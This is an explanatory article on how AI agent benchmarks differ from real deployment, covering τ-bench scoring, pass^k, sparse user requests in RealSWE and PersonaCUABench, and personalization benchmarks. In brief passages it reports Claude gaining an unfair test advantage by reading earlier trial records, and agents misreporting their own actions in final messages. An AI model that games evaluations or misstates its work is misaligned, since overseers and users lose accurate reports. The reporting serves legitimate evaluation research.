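# The gap between agent benchmarks and real deployment

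## The parts of an agent benchmark and what they leave out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools or operating software. It might look up an order and arrange a refund, fix a bug in a program, or fill in a form on a website. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a method for scoring the results, so that researchers can compare agents on the same test.

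In an agent benchmark, the instructions are usually clear, the tools work, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and the cost of an attempt hardly matters. A deployed agent has to deal with people who leave things out or change their minds, services that time out, stock that runs low, an employer with a budget, and sometimes competitors. The gap between agent benchmarks and real deployment is how much these conditions affect what an agent gets done. Researchers often study it by adding one of the missing conditions to an existing benchmark and rerunning the agents.

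### What a benchmark consists of

Most agent benchmarks have an instruction, an environment, tools, a checker, a harness and some limits, and some also have a user. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) has all seven. It comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and in the retail half the agent serves customers of an online shop.

The environment is the software, data and other actors that the agent's actions affect. Here it consists of databases with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent reaches them through 15 tools, which are small Python functions. Seven of them change the data, for instance by cancelling an order. A policy document sets out the shop's rules. The simulated user is a second language model that plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. The checker is the program or judge that decides whether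 the agent completed the task. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a step limit. The limit here is 30 actions per task, counting both tool calls and messages.

A benchmark score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. For example, Yao and colleagues found that leading models did better when they used their built-in tool-calling format than when the harness had them write out actions as text.

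Other well-known benchmarks have fewer parts. SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, for example, have no customer for the agent to talk to. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets a bug report from a Python project, and the project's test suite is the checker. In OSWorld, the agent operates a desktop computer, and scripts then inspect the files and settings it leaves behind.

### One retail task from start to finish

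In the first task in the τ-bench appendix, the simulated user is a customer named Yusuf Rossi, whose brief includes his postcode and order number. He wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with RGB backlighting, he will accept one without a backlight. He wants both exchanges handled together.

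Rossi's opening message mentions only "a couple of exchanges". The agent, OpenAI's gpt-4o, asks for his email address because the policy requires it to identify the customer. Rossi would rather not give one, so he offers his name and postcode, which the policy also accepts. The agent uses them to look up his user ID. Rossi then describes only the keyboard. The agent reads the order, which has five items and the status "delivered", and then the list of keyboard variants. The one Rossi wants is out of stock, so the agent offers two alternatives. Rossi picks the unlit one at $269.16 and confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool with that single item, and the order's status changes to "exchange requested".

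That call makes the agent fail the task, because the agent can make only one exchange call per order and must collect every item to be exchanged before making it. When Rossi brings up the thermostat, the agent finds the right replacement and gets a second confirmation, but the tool returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered. The agent then hands the case to a human.

The task's annotation is one exchange call with both old items and both new ones. The checker compares the database that this call would produce with the one the agent left behind. They differ by a thermostat, so the score is 0. In general, the score is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. The factor r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. Nothing else affects the score,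 so an agent can look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this check can be too lenient, since an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking for confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. The failure was also not entirely the agent's fault, because the simulated Rossi raised his items one at a time and approved the first exchange without knowing the rule. Yao and colleagues defend this as realistic because real customers do not know a shop's rules either.

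### Counting repeated attempts

Both the agent and the simulated user generate their words partly at random, so the same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next. For customer service, where each customer gets one attempt, Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of consistency, pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and compute

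pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every group of k trials that one could draw from the n. The numerator counts the groups that contain nothing but successes.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, its average success rate is 75%. Those trials form 70 groups of four, of which 15 contain only successes, so pass^4, the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed, is 15/70, or about 21%. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates on average because a lucky run raises the result more than an equally unlucky run lowers it. The older measure pass@k, common in code generation, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Here pass@4 is 100%, since any four of the eight trials include a success.

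An average score can hide how consistently an agent solves each task. If an agent always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 75%, and so is its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts. If it instead solves every task three times in four, its average is still 75%, but its pass^8 is about 10%. In the original experiments, with models from 2024 and earlier, gpt-4o averaged 61% on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

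### What each part idealises

Yusuf Rossi has a name, an address and an order, but no past behaviour from which an agent could guess that he would accept a keyboard without a backlight. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 earlier benchmarks on whether an agent can work out missing details from the user's history and whether it must ask the user for others. Mind2Web, VisualWebArena, OSWorld and AndroidWorld, which cover websites, desktops and phones, have neither a user history nor a user to ask. τ-bench and τ²-bench provide only a user to ask, PersonalWAB and Persona2Web provide only a history, and just two of the 20, VitaBench 2.0 and KnowU-Bench, provide both. *MyPCBench* (2026) notes that the user in GAIA, a test of general assistants, has no identity at all. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) adds that none of the benchmarks it compares sets the same task for different users,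 so they can't measure whether an agent serves some people worse than others.

The request in an agent benchmark is usually complete. WebArena, for example, has 812 web tasks with fixed instructions. τ-bench is an exception because the customer reveals what they want over several messages, but those messages follow a brief that fixes every choice in advance.

Tools in benchmarks are usually reliable. In Rossi's conversation, the only error came from the agent's own earlier call. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts working conditions into insufficient (missing software or resources), unstable (network and tool failures) and noisy (distracting files or bad data). According to the paper, OfficeBench and OdysseyBench, two tests of office work, have none of these conditions. SetupBench has insufficient conditions, ComplexMCP has unstable and noisy ones, and ToolSandbox and APEX-Agents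 have only noisy ones. Such classifications depend on how each category is defined. The paper describes ToolSandbox as a study of insufficient information, but doesn't classify its conditions as insufficient because that category refers to software and resources.

In most benchmarks, the environment also changes only when the agent acts, as Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) observe in *Gaia2*. While gpt-4o works out which keyboard to offer, for example, nobody buys one. *ARE* (2025), which describes the simulation platform Gaia2 runs on, counts τ-bench and SWE-bench among these static benchmarks. The tools don't change either, whereas real systems gain functions, revise their interfaces and retire old features, as *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) argues. Some benchmarks do vary because web pages and service responses differ between runs, but nobody designed those changes as part of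 the test.

Even fewer benchmarks include rivals. In most, no other customer buys the last thermostat in stock, and no competing shop cuts its prices. Some benchmarks for business decisions do include other firms. *ERPBench* (2026) runs the same model on the same problem twice, once against fixed opponents and once in a market shared with other agents.

Finally, step budgets are loose. τ-bench's 30-action cap and Gaia2's 200-step cap stop runaway attempts, but an agent that succeeds on its last permitted step scores the same as one that succeeds on its fifth. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), standard reports leave out whether the agent acted in time and how much it cost. Froger and colleagues are an exception because they also plot success against cost.

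Nearly all of these comparison tables come from people introducing a new benchmark, who naturally choose features that their own benchmark has. The choice of features is therefore more doubtful than the entries, which anyone can check against the older benchmark. None of the tables measures how much a missing feature matters.

### Why designers leave these things out

The strongest reason to leave things out of a benchmark is clear scoring. The τ-bench checker works only because each task has a single correct final database. If the brief did not fix a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and a faultless agent would fail half the time. Yao and colleagues therefore revised each brief until they found no ambiguity left, and ran every retail task more than 40 times with gpt-4-turbo to find suspicious ones. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026),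 in which agents build customer-service agents for a client, describes the same trade-off: "We trade realism for control by design". Every fact the agent needs is available from a document or the simulated client, and the documents agree with each other, neither of which is guaranteed with a real client.

To make results reproducible, Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment. It reports internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the records of earlier trials. Such leftover records also violate pass^k's assumption that attempts are independent.

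Running agent benchmarks also takes money and time. With gpt-4o as the agent and gpt-4 as the customer, one attempt at a τ-bench retail task cost 61 cents, including 23 cents for the customer. By 2025, a single pass over all of τ²-bench cost about $40 with gpt-4.1 in both roles, so estimating pass^8 for one model would cost at least $320. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used existing logs to separate the time the model spent generating from the time it spent waiting for its environment. Waiting took about 34% of evaluation time on WebArena, which needs working websites, and about 41% on τ²-bench, which needs a second model to play the user. It took almost none on AIME, a set of mathematics problems with no environment. The logs covered only one agent per benchmark, and the shares would change with a faster or slower model, so these figures are only rough estimates.

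Yang and colleagues simplified the environment to fix this. Their agents fill gaps in timetables, meal plans and similar grids, and every tool call reads from a static file. The test is fast and repeatable enough to run while a model is still in training. But it has no user, faults or events, so it is less like a workplace than the benchmarks it improves on.

### Putting a condition back

Retrofitting a benchmark means adding a missing deployment condition while keeping the same tasks. Researchers can then make a paired comparison by running the same agent on those tasks with and without that condition. Because both runs use equally hard tasks, a difference in scores comes from the condition or from chance.

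Froger and colleagues show that retrofitting a benchmark can take little work. They made two altered copies of each of 160 phone-assistant scenarios. In one copy, tools fail at random or change their call format, and irrelevant events such as spam emails arrive. In the other, the agent can't operate some apps directly and has to message other agents that run them. Neither copy needed new annotations, because the checker evaluates only changes to the environment, and the correct final changes were still the same. A retrofit that altered the right answer would need a new answer key. Any retrofit also has to keep the task solvable, meaning that the agent can still complete it correctly with the information and tools it has. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this a formal constraint when adding user noise (such as vague or contradictory requests) and tool noise (such as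 failed or misleading tool output) to existing benchmarks.

Each deployment condition missing from agent benchmarks corresponds to a different part of the benchmark. The examples below include *EvoArena* (2026), which turns static benchmarks into chains of successive versions, and *AgentSLABench* (2026), which sets computing, time and network budgets for each task.

| Part | Usual idealisation | Change | Example |
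|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Complete request | Vague, contradictory or drifting messages | Wang and colleagues |
| User | Anonymous | One person's data across all applications | *MyPCBench*, on OSWorld's design |
| Tools | Reliable | Failures and partial or misleading output | Wang and colleagues; Froger and colleagues |
| Environment | Static | Successive versions of software, rules and preferences | *EvoArena* |
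| Other actors | No rivals | A market shared with other agents | *ERPBench* |
| Limits | Loose | Declared budgets for each task | *AgentSLABench* |

*MyPCBench*, *ERPBench* and *AgentSLABench* are new benchmarks and not strict retrofits, but they change the same parts.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends τ-bench with a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. For example, the agent can switch on roaming at the company's end, but only the customer can turn off the phone's airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through it. The designers built the tasks from small faults, each with one function that causes it, one that repairs it and one that tests whether the repair worked. Some simulated customers also get a persona to act out, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who is uneasy with technology.

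Tying the simulated customer to a mock phone made it more reliable. Human reviewers found errors by the simulated customer in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline. Barres and colleagues then removed the customer, gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it operate every tool itself. Success rates were lower with the customer than without, by 18 points for gpt-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. An agent working through a customer lacks both the summary and direct control of all the tools, so the drop can't be attributed to conversation alone.

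Those drops are in percentage points. The paper's phrase "18% drop" could be read as a relative drop, but Sierra's *𝜏²-bench*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the figure in points. Since gpt-4.1 scored 34% with the customer present, it must have scored about 52% without the customer, and the relative drop is about 35%.

Which agent appears to have lost more can depend on whether the drop in score is absolute or relative. When Wang and colleagues added tool noise to τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.61, a drop of 20 points, or 25%. DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older and weaker model, fell from 0.47 to 0.31, a drop of 16 points, or 34%. GPT-5.2 lost more tasks, but DeepSeek lost a larger share of the tasks it could do before. The four-point difference between the absolute drops is small enough to be chance, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and does not rank the models.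 Relative drops make weak agents look fragile because they divide by a small number, while absolute drops can make an agent with a low starting score look robust. Readers can calculate both drops if they have the scores from before and after the change.

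## Requests written the way real users write them

The simplest way to adapt an existing benchmark is to change only the first message the agent receives. But the checker still tests for everything in the original request, including anything the new one leaves out.

### What developers type

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the main public source of real requests to coding agents. It collects sessions with agents such as Claude Code and Codex from developers who installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish the logs alongside their code. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

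In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used an earlier release of about 5,900 sessions to study how real requests differ from benchmark problems. They took the first message of each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or help with a bug. More than half of these were not typed by a person. A language model had written 542, nearly all of them plans from Claude Code, and another 273 contained text inserted by a tool. They removed these and a few others, which left 718 prompts.

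For comparison, they took 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that covers larger projects and more programming languages. GPT-5.4 sorted the text into fields based on GitHub's standard issue forms, and human annotators checked samples. A bug report can contain the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the environment (such as software versions) and additional information, such as links or dates. A feature request can contain the requested feature, the motivation for it and additional information.

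Most real prompts (88%) contained only the problem or the requested feature, sometimes with a little additional information, compared with 7% of benchmark problems. The differences were largest for the fields that explain what the user wants. Only 5% of real bug reports stated the desired behaviour, compared with 74% of those in the benchmarks, and only 9% of real feature requests gave a motivation, compared with 96% in the benchmarks. Most real prompts (87%) were casual in tone, while most benchmark problems (94%) were formal.

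These figures describe what some developers type, but agents also receive machine-written requests. The 542 machine-written messages opened real sessions too, and a plan from Claude Code probably contains more detail than a one-line complaint. Baumann and colleagues warn that their developers are early adopters working on public code, that about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and that the logs can miss sessions in which the user threw away all of the agent's work. If vague requests end that way more often than detailed ones, the collection makes real requests look more complete than they are.

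### One issue in two versions

Kim and colleagues turned the benchmark problems into "task families", sets of requests for the same fix. GPT-5.4 split each problem statement into fields without changing the text. It then rewrote each field in the most common style of the real prompts: casual, imperative, confident and without "I". It left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. Researchers can combine the fields however they like, and the tests are the same for every version.

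The invented bug report below, about a function that reads durations, has all five fields. The most common realistic version keeps only the first field.

| Field | Original issue | Sparse request |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | `parse_duration("1h30")` returns 3600 seconds. The function silently ignores the digits after the "h". | `parse_duration("1h30")` returns 3600 and ignores the 30. Fix it. |
| Desired behaviour | The function should raise a `ValueError`, because the 30 has no unit. | None |
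| Reproduction steps | Install the package, open a Python shell and call the function with "1h30". | None |
| Environment | Version 2.4.1, Python 3.11, Ubuntu 22.04 | None |
| Additional information | Found while preparing the scheduler release. | None |

An agent given the sparse request could reasonably make the function return 5,400 seconds, or an hour and a half. The tests expect an error, so this fix would fail. If the function already rejects a bare "30", the agent could find that precedent in the code and infer that it should raise an error here too. Otherwise, only the user knows which behavior is correct. The reproduction steps and version numbers matter less, because the agent can call the function itself and look up the version.

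Each problem had to contain every field so that the researchers could use any combination of them, and only 302 problems did. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment details, which the researchers filled in from the software container that each task runs in. GPT-5.6 Terra then checked all 403 candidates. On samples that two people had also scored, it matched their consensus for 97% of field assignments and 99% of rewrites. The researchers dropped 22 candidates that had text in the wrong field, leaving 381 families, made up of 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The selected tasks were harder than the excluded ones, as DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 54% of the selected tasks with the original wording, compared with 63% of the excluded tasks.

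An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Spandan Garg, Benjamin Steenhoek and Yufan Huang, also rewrote existing coding tasks to match the way developers talk to agents. According to Kim and colleagues, its rewrites changed several properties of a request at once. A lower score could therefore come from missing information, informal wording or both. With task families, researchers can change one property at a time.

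### What sparse requests cost

For their main test, Kim and colleagues used one sparse version from each family. About three quarters contained only the problem or requested feature, as in the real prompts, and the rest included more information. Seven models attempted the original and sparse versions three times each, with the same simple harness and a limit of 100 steps. All seven solved fewer tasks with sparse requests, and their scores fell by an average of 6.4 points, or 14% of the original score.

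| Model | Original (%) | Sparse (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | 8.0 | 15 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | 6.6 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | 8.0 | 16 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | 5.1 | 10 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 5.4 | 13 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | 4.0 | 12 |

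The drops were calculated from unrounded scores. None of these models was a leading one when the paper appeared in August 2026, and Kim and colleagues caution that GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 might behave differently.

MiMo V2.5 Pro also rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it leads Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point on sparse requests. The change in the gap between those two models is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but this is weak evidence because they are one of 21 possible pairs. It is safer to conclude that they are about equally good on sparse requests. That could still matter to a buyer, since MiMo V2.5 Pro costs 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus costs 16.1.

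Scores fell by 9.1 points on average for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. To find out why, Kim and colleagues tested four of the models again, removing one field at a time. For bug fixes, removing the additional information, environment details and reproduction steps lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0 points, a significant drop for all four models. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The motivation adds less because a feature request already includes the desired behaviour.

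*Asking What Matters* (2026) offers similar evidence. It categorizes the information an agent would need but could not find in 112 SWE-bench issues that human experts had marked as badly underspecified. Only 12% of these issues lacked reproduction steps the agent would need, and 3% lacked necessary version or environment details.

Wording alone made little difference. When Kim and colleagues kept all the fields and changed only the style, average scores on bug fixes did not change, and scores on feature requests fell by 1.8 points. None of the eight comparisons was significant. However, a language model wrote all the rewrites in one style and preserved the technical details, so the result doesn't cover users who misremember a function's name or describe the wrong symptom.

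The 8 points for desired behaviour may also overstate what an ordinary user would gain by adding a sentence describing it. SWE-bench Pro problems come with a list of requirements describing the behaviour the tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged this list into the problem statement before splitting the statement into fields. In those tasks, removing the desired behaviour probably also removes some of these requirements, which few users would have written.

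### The same task from different people

In RealSWE, every request has the style of the same typical developer. *PersonaCUABench*, published in October 2026, includes requests for the same task from different people. Its agents use a web browser to complete 74 tasks taken from two existing benchmarks, Odysseys and REAL. Of these tasks, 38 involve finding information on live websites, and 36 involve actions such as ordering food or sending a job offer on replicas of real sites.

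The 44 personas include one from each of four groups in each of 11 subject areas: experts, older adults, young adults and "practical" users with a deadline. Each persona has a profile of 37 attributes, such as income, patience and eyesight. GPT-5.6-terra plays the user, a role the paper calls the persona agent. It receives the profile and the original instruction, then writes the opening message in that person's own words. Its prompt tells it to mention a website only if this person would know and care about it, and that it can leave things out because the assistant can ask.

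The agent under test sees only that message. It can ask up to five questions, which the persona agent answers from the original instruction. If the answer isn't there, the persona agent makes up one that fits the profile. For comparison, each agent also attempts every task with the original instruction.

Task completion is the share of a task's requirements that the agent meets. In the information tasks, a language model judges each requirement separately. In the action tasks, a program checks the final state of the site and passes or fails the whole task. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, average completion fell 36%, from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the personas' requests. The drop for individual models ranged from 28% to 45%.

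| Who asks | Task completion | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | 4.04 |
| Experts | 0.504 | 3.59 |
| Practical users | 0.445 | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 0.414 | 3.42 |
| Older adults | 0.402 | 3.10 |

Model rankings varied by user group. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second of nine models with the original instructions but seventh with those written in the style of older adults. The groups differ in age, education, income, seniority and time pressure at once, so the results can't show which of these matters. The results also depend on a language model's imitation of retired people's writing, which may not match how they actually write.

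The 36% drop is not comparable with RealSWE's 14%. Kim and colleagues matched the amount of missing information to real prompts, whereas in PersonaCUABench it depends on the persona agent and its prompt. The personas also add their own requests, such as a price limit or a chance to check before anything is sent. PersonaCUABench is therefore more useful for finding what goes wrong than for estimating how much agents' performance would drop with real users.

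### What went wrong

*PersonaCUABench* examines the 1,230 runs in which an agent scored lower with a persona than with the original instruction for the same task. In 59.9% of them, the agent attempted the user's request but got at least one requirement wrong. For example, one practical user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The agent met three of the four requirements, but the user rated their satisfaction two out of five.

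In 17.1% of the losing runs, the agent missed only requirements that the user never mentioned. In one task, the original instruction named three businesses, but the older user asked only for a nearby gym. Kimi K3 found a different gym and failed every requirement.

In another 11.2%, the agent stopped because the user had told it to, and the checker counted this as a failure. One older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before a job offer went out. MiniMax M3 filled in the offer and stopped. The checker gave it zero, while the user gave it five out of five. In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped early without being asked.

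Unmentioned requirements accounted for 23% of the losing runs for older adults but only 6% for experts. Experts more often asked to see a draft first, and runs that stopped for this reason made up 20% of their losing runs.

The persona agent gives each satisfaction rating in character. Even when an agent met every requirement, the personas gave it the top rating only 63% of the time, compared with 84% for the original instructions. In 56% of failed action tasks, the personas believed that the agent had done the job. That share fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. Some had asked for a draft and got one, but in other cases the agent misreported what it had done in its final message.

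The persona agent's satisfaction ratings are rough. When two human annotators rated a sample of the same runs, each matched the agent's score only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point nearly 80% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped at the same point in the job-offer task as MiniMax M3, for the same persona, and got two out of five. So the small differences in satisfaction between groups deserve little weight.

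### Two remedies that did not help

*PersonaCUABench* also tests two remedies on GPT-6 Astra, using the same opening messages as before. The first is to show the agent the user's profile. With the profile, completion fell by 2.7 points on information tasks and rose by 2.8 points on action tasks, though the rise could easily be due to chance.

The profile mainly changed how much the agent wrote. Experts got longer answers and liked them better, but the agent completed no more of their tasks. Older users got shorter answers that met fewer requirements, and completion of their information tasks fell by 7 points. An agent can learn from a profile that someone is frugal and impatient, but not which three businesses that person wants to hear about.

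The second remedy was to make the agent ask at least one question before acting. The completion rate on the personas' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance. One problem is that agents tend to ask about the wrong things. In the main experiment, the nine models asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said.

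The other problem is the simulated user. In the main experiment, 78% of its answers added details not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent didn't ask and passed.

On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question lowered completion from 0.583 to 0.472, because the persona agent invented new conditions and the model followed them. A real user who knows what they want might give better answers, and a different model might ask better questions, so this experiment doesn't show that questions are useless.

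### How much of the loss is the agent's failure

Style had so little effect in RealSWE that nearly all of the drop comes from missing information. A careful agent could have found some of that information in the repository, but only the user knew the rest. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewrites preserved the meaning of each field, but not that a skilled programmer could still pass the tests with the sparse version. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 6.4 points were lost to information that no agent could have found in the repository.

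Agents could recover much of the performance lost to vague requests by asking the user questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to remove the detail from SWE-bench Verified issues, then let agents question a simulated user who had the full text. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks this way as it did with the full issue, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%. Both are old models now. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so the agents could get help that wasn't in the full issue.

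Agents in RealSWE can't ask anyone for clarification, so some of their failures come from the design of the test. But deployed agents seldom ask even when they can. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns.

Results from longer conversations also suggest that agents often recover from a failure on the first message. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a simulated developer who replies after each attempt. The agents solved between 10% and 32% of the 72 tasks on the opening request, and between 57% and 82% by the eighth turn. Missing information explains only part of this rise. The developer's replies draw on test results, so the agents also learn what they got wrong, and 22 of the tasks include a second bug that comes up only later. For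 every task, Wu and colleagues compared the information available to the agent with the behaviour that the tests check, and revised the material where it fell short, a precaution that RealSWE lacks.

Memorization could hide some of the performance loss. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder filled in missing details from prior knowledge of the projects. An agent that has memorized a published fix can solve the task without much of the request, so sparse requests may reduce performance more on private or new code than on SWE-bench.

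In PersonaCUABench, part of the drop comes from scoring runs against the original instruction. In 138 of the losing runs (11.2%), the user had asked the agent to stop. All were action tasks, which are scored 0 or 1, so each run lost a full point. If the checker had credited these runs, average completion with personas would have been about 0.49 instead of 0.44, and the drop about 20 points instead of 25. Scoring therefore accounts for at least a fifth of the drop. The true share is probably larger, since the older user who asked for a nearby gym also got what they wanted.

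The effect of missing information is harder to estimate. The 17.1% figure includes only runs in which every missed requirement was one the user hadn't mentioned, but many of the 59.9% that the agent "got wrong" also included such a requirement. By the paper's detailed counts, about a third of all losing runs did. Agents could have asked about these requirements, but on information tasks, when they asked about something the user had left out, they met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. With the original instructions, agents met the same requirements 61% of the time.

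That leaves at most about 70% of the losing runs as possible failures by the agent. This figure is too high because it includes runs that also missed an unmentioned requirement, and some that failed through bad luck, since each model attempted each request only once. The split between stated and unstated requirements is also unreliable. A language model decided whether the user had raised each requirement, and its agreement with two human annotators was only 0.47 and 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

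## Profiles, histories and preferences of individual users

Some requests leave out details that depend on the user, whereas the desired behaviour missing from a bug report is the same whoever sent it. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of "order me lunch", where the right order depends on the user's diet, budget, favourite delivery app and way of paying. Without this information, an agent can only guess, and a checker cannot judge whether the order is right.

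Researchers have three main ways to give an agent this knowledge. They can write a profile that states the user's preferences, which the agent only has to read. They can supply a log of past behaviour and leave the agent to infer the preferences. Or they can fill a computer or an account with one person's data, so that the agent also has to find the relevant records. The profile experiment in PersonaCUABench suggested that a profile helps only if it contains the missing detail.

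### Shopping and browsing histories

PersonalWAB, introduced in *Large Language Models Empowered Personalized Web Agents* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024), is one of the first benchmarks of this kind. It uses the purchases and ratings of 1,000 real users from a dataset of Amazon reviews. The first 80% of each user's records, sorted by date, became their history, and the last 10% supplied the test tasks. A language model wrote a profile of each user, including their price range, favourite brands and a guess at their age and occupation. It also wrote the requests, because collecting real ones from so many people would have been too difficult.

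The agent has to find a product, recommend one or write a review by calling functions instead of operating a website. The checker compares the result with a product the person bought and liked, or with the review they wrote. Cai and colleagues found that a model they trained to use relevant past purchases did better than existing web agents.

Scoring an agent against a user's real purchase is strict, since someone who bought one pair of headphones might have been just as happy with another. The profiles could also reveal the answers, because Cai and colleagues based them on each user's entire history, which may include the purchases reserved for testing.

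*Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) tests agents on live websites, but with invented users. GPT-4o generated 50 profiles and about 2,050 log entries for each, covering a year of searches, site visits, purchases, bookings and reviews. The agent can search the log but never sees the profile. Only 3.56% of entries contain the exact words of a preference, so the agent has to infer most preferences from what the user did.

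Each task comes in three versions, from clear to vague. In one example, the clear version is a request for a female doctor near Southside Jacksonville on zocdoc.com. The second version replaces the site's name with "my preferred website". The vaguest also replaces the place with "my usual area" and the doctor's gender with "my preferred provider gender". GPT-5-mini judges from the agent's actions and reasoning whether it found the right log entries, applied them and finished the task. The agent succeeds only if it gets full marks on all three.

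The five models in *Persona2Web*, which included GPT-4.1 and o3, never succeeded on vague requests without the log, and the best success rate with it was 13%. The 0% follows almost directly from the scoring, because an agent can't find the right entries in a log it doesn't have. The 13% is more informative, but it reflects trouble with live websites as well as with understanding the user. The vague requests are also more helpful than most real ones, because a phrase like "my preferred website" tells the agent what to look up.

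### A log and someone to ask

In KnowU-Bench, Chen and colleagues let agents ask the user questions, because a log doesn't always contain the information an agent needs. The benchmark runs on a simulated Android phone with 23 apps and has four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The agent gets a dated log of what the user did on the phone, including irrelevant entries. gpt-4o plays the user and answers the agent's questions from the user's profile.

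A program checks facts, such as whether the agent placed an order, and a language model scores how well the result suits the user. The task's score is a weighted average of the two, and the model's score gets more weight when more of the task depends on preferences. A task counts as a success only if its score is above 0.99.

Eleven models attempted 42 tasks with complete instructions and 86 that depended on the user's preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall. It completed 94% of the easier tasks with complete instructions and 71% of the harder ones, but only 44% of the preference tasks. MAI-UI-8B, a small model built for operating screens, completed all the easier tasks with complete instructions but no more than 16% of the preference tasks. The two sets contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

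In two thirds of its failures on preference tasks, Sonnet 4.6 hadn't asked the user enough, and in another 27% it satisfied only some of the user's preferences. It misunderstood a preference in 2% and had trouble operating the phone in 4%. Asking more often is not enough by itself, since Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded less often.

Results also varied by user. Seed 2.0 Pro averaged 71% for the researcher but 49% for the grandmother, who was the hardest user for the models on average. But the four users don't all have the same tasks, so these differences may come more from the tasks than from the users.

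The irrelevant log entries did no visible harm. When Chen and colleagues removed them for three small models, success rates fell by 2 to 5 points, or at most seven tasks out of 150. The drop may be due to chance, but its small size suggests that these models made little use of the log.

A user's habits can also determine whether an agent should act at all. In another 64 tasks, the user makes no request. The agent might notice that the user has arrived at the office in the morning, and it has to decide whether to order coffee, ask first or do nothing. On these tasks, 60% of Sonnet 4.6's failures came from intervening when it should have left the user alone.

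### A computer full of one person's data

*MyPCBench*, published in June 2026, fills a Linux desktop with the personal records of Michael Scott, the office manager in the American television series *The Office*. The agent gets no profile or log, only his name, his email address and a list of 17 web applications modelled on services such as Gmail, Uber and Chase. It has to find anything else it needs in his 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 402 food deliveries and other records. These records are consistent with each other, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in his calendar, bank account, bookings and messages.

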